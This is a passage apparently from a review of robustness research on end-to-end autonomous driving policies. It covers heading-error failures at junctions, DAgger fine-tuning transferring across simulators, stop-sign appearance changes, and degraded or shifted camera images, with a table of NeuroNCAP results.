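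The failures often began with a small error in the car's direction. Gao and colleagues tested three policies on turns they normally passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it towards one side, left or right depending on the policy, made the policies fail between a fifth and a third of these turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. In another experiment, they corrected each plan in failed turns for the car's error in direction, typically by less than 2 degrees, and about half of the turns succeeded. Most of the policies steer back from such errors on straight roads but let them grow in junctions, so compounding error depends on the kind of road as well as on the policy.

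Practice in one simulator helped a driving model make turns there and in two others. Gao and colleagues took openpilot's open-source lane-keeping model, which wasn't designed for junctions, and trained 5% of its parameters, first on recordings and then with DAgger in AlpaSim. The share of turns it passed rose from 19% to 76% in AlpaSim, from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM.

Removing the examples labelled in situations the policy itself had reached lowered these results by 9, 14 and 15 points respectively. Those examples therefore mattered at least as much in the simulators where the policy had never trained. The training signal was again a teacher's path, not a reward. Two of the other policies, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, had been trained with reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues didn't test versions without it.

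### Weather and cameras

Of the following results on weather and cameras, Zhang and colleagues' experiment in CARLA comes closest to comparing one policy with and without reinforcement learning, though none makes exactly that comparison. In dense traffic in a new town, a student's performance depended far more on whether it had copied Roach or the rule-based autopilot than on whether the weather was familiar.

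Snow on a sign can still impair a policy's driving. When Gerstenecker and colleagues changed how stop signs looked, for example with snow or stickers, the share of scenes in which SimLingo committed a stopping violation rose from 6% to 33%. Three other policies were unaffected. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded the camera images of Impromptu-VLA, a model that also receives its own recent movements as input. They measured its path error on recordings and its safety score (higher is better) in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that stages imminent collisions.

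| Camera image | Path error (m) | Safety score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.311 | 1.56 | 76.6 |
| Replaced by random noise | 0.323 | 1.47 | 73.7 |
| Removed | 0.333 | 1.33 | 79.3 |
| Resolution reduced by 75% | 0.318 | 1.13 | 83.9 |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.07 | 85.0 |

Removing the image added only 2 centimetres to the path error in the open-loop test, so that test would hardly reveal a failed camera. In closed loop, a blurred image was worse than none, possibly because the model still acts on unreliable information from the blur. But the policy was weak, hitting something in 77% of scenes even with a clear image, so the experiment doesn't show how a good policy would cope with a damaged camera.

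A working camera can also be in a different position than in training, for example when a manufacturer puts the same policy into a taller car. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes a CARLA study by Stelzer and colleagues, who found that policies drove worse when their sensors were arranged differently than in training. Training with several arrangements made the policies more robust. VR-Drive, which the paper also describes, gets similar variety without extra cars by rendering the training scenes from random camera positions.
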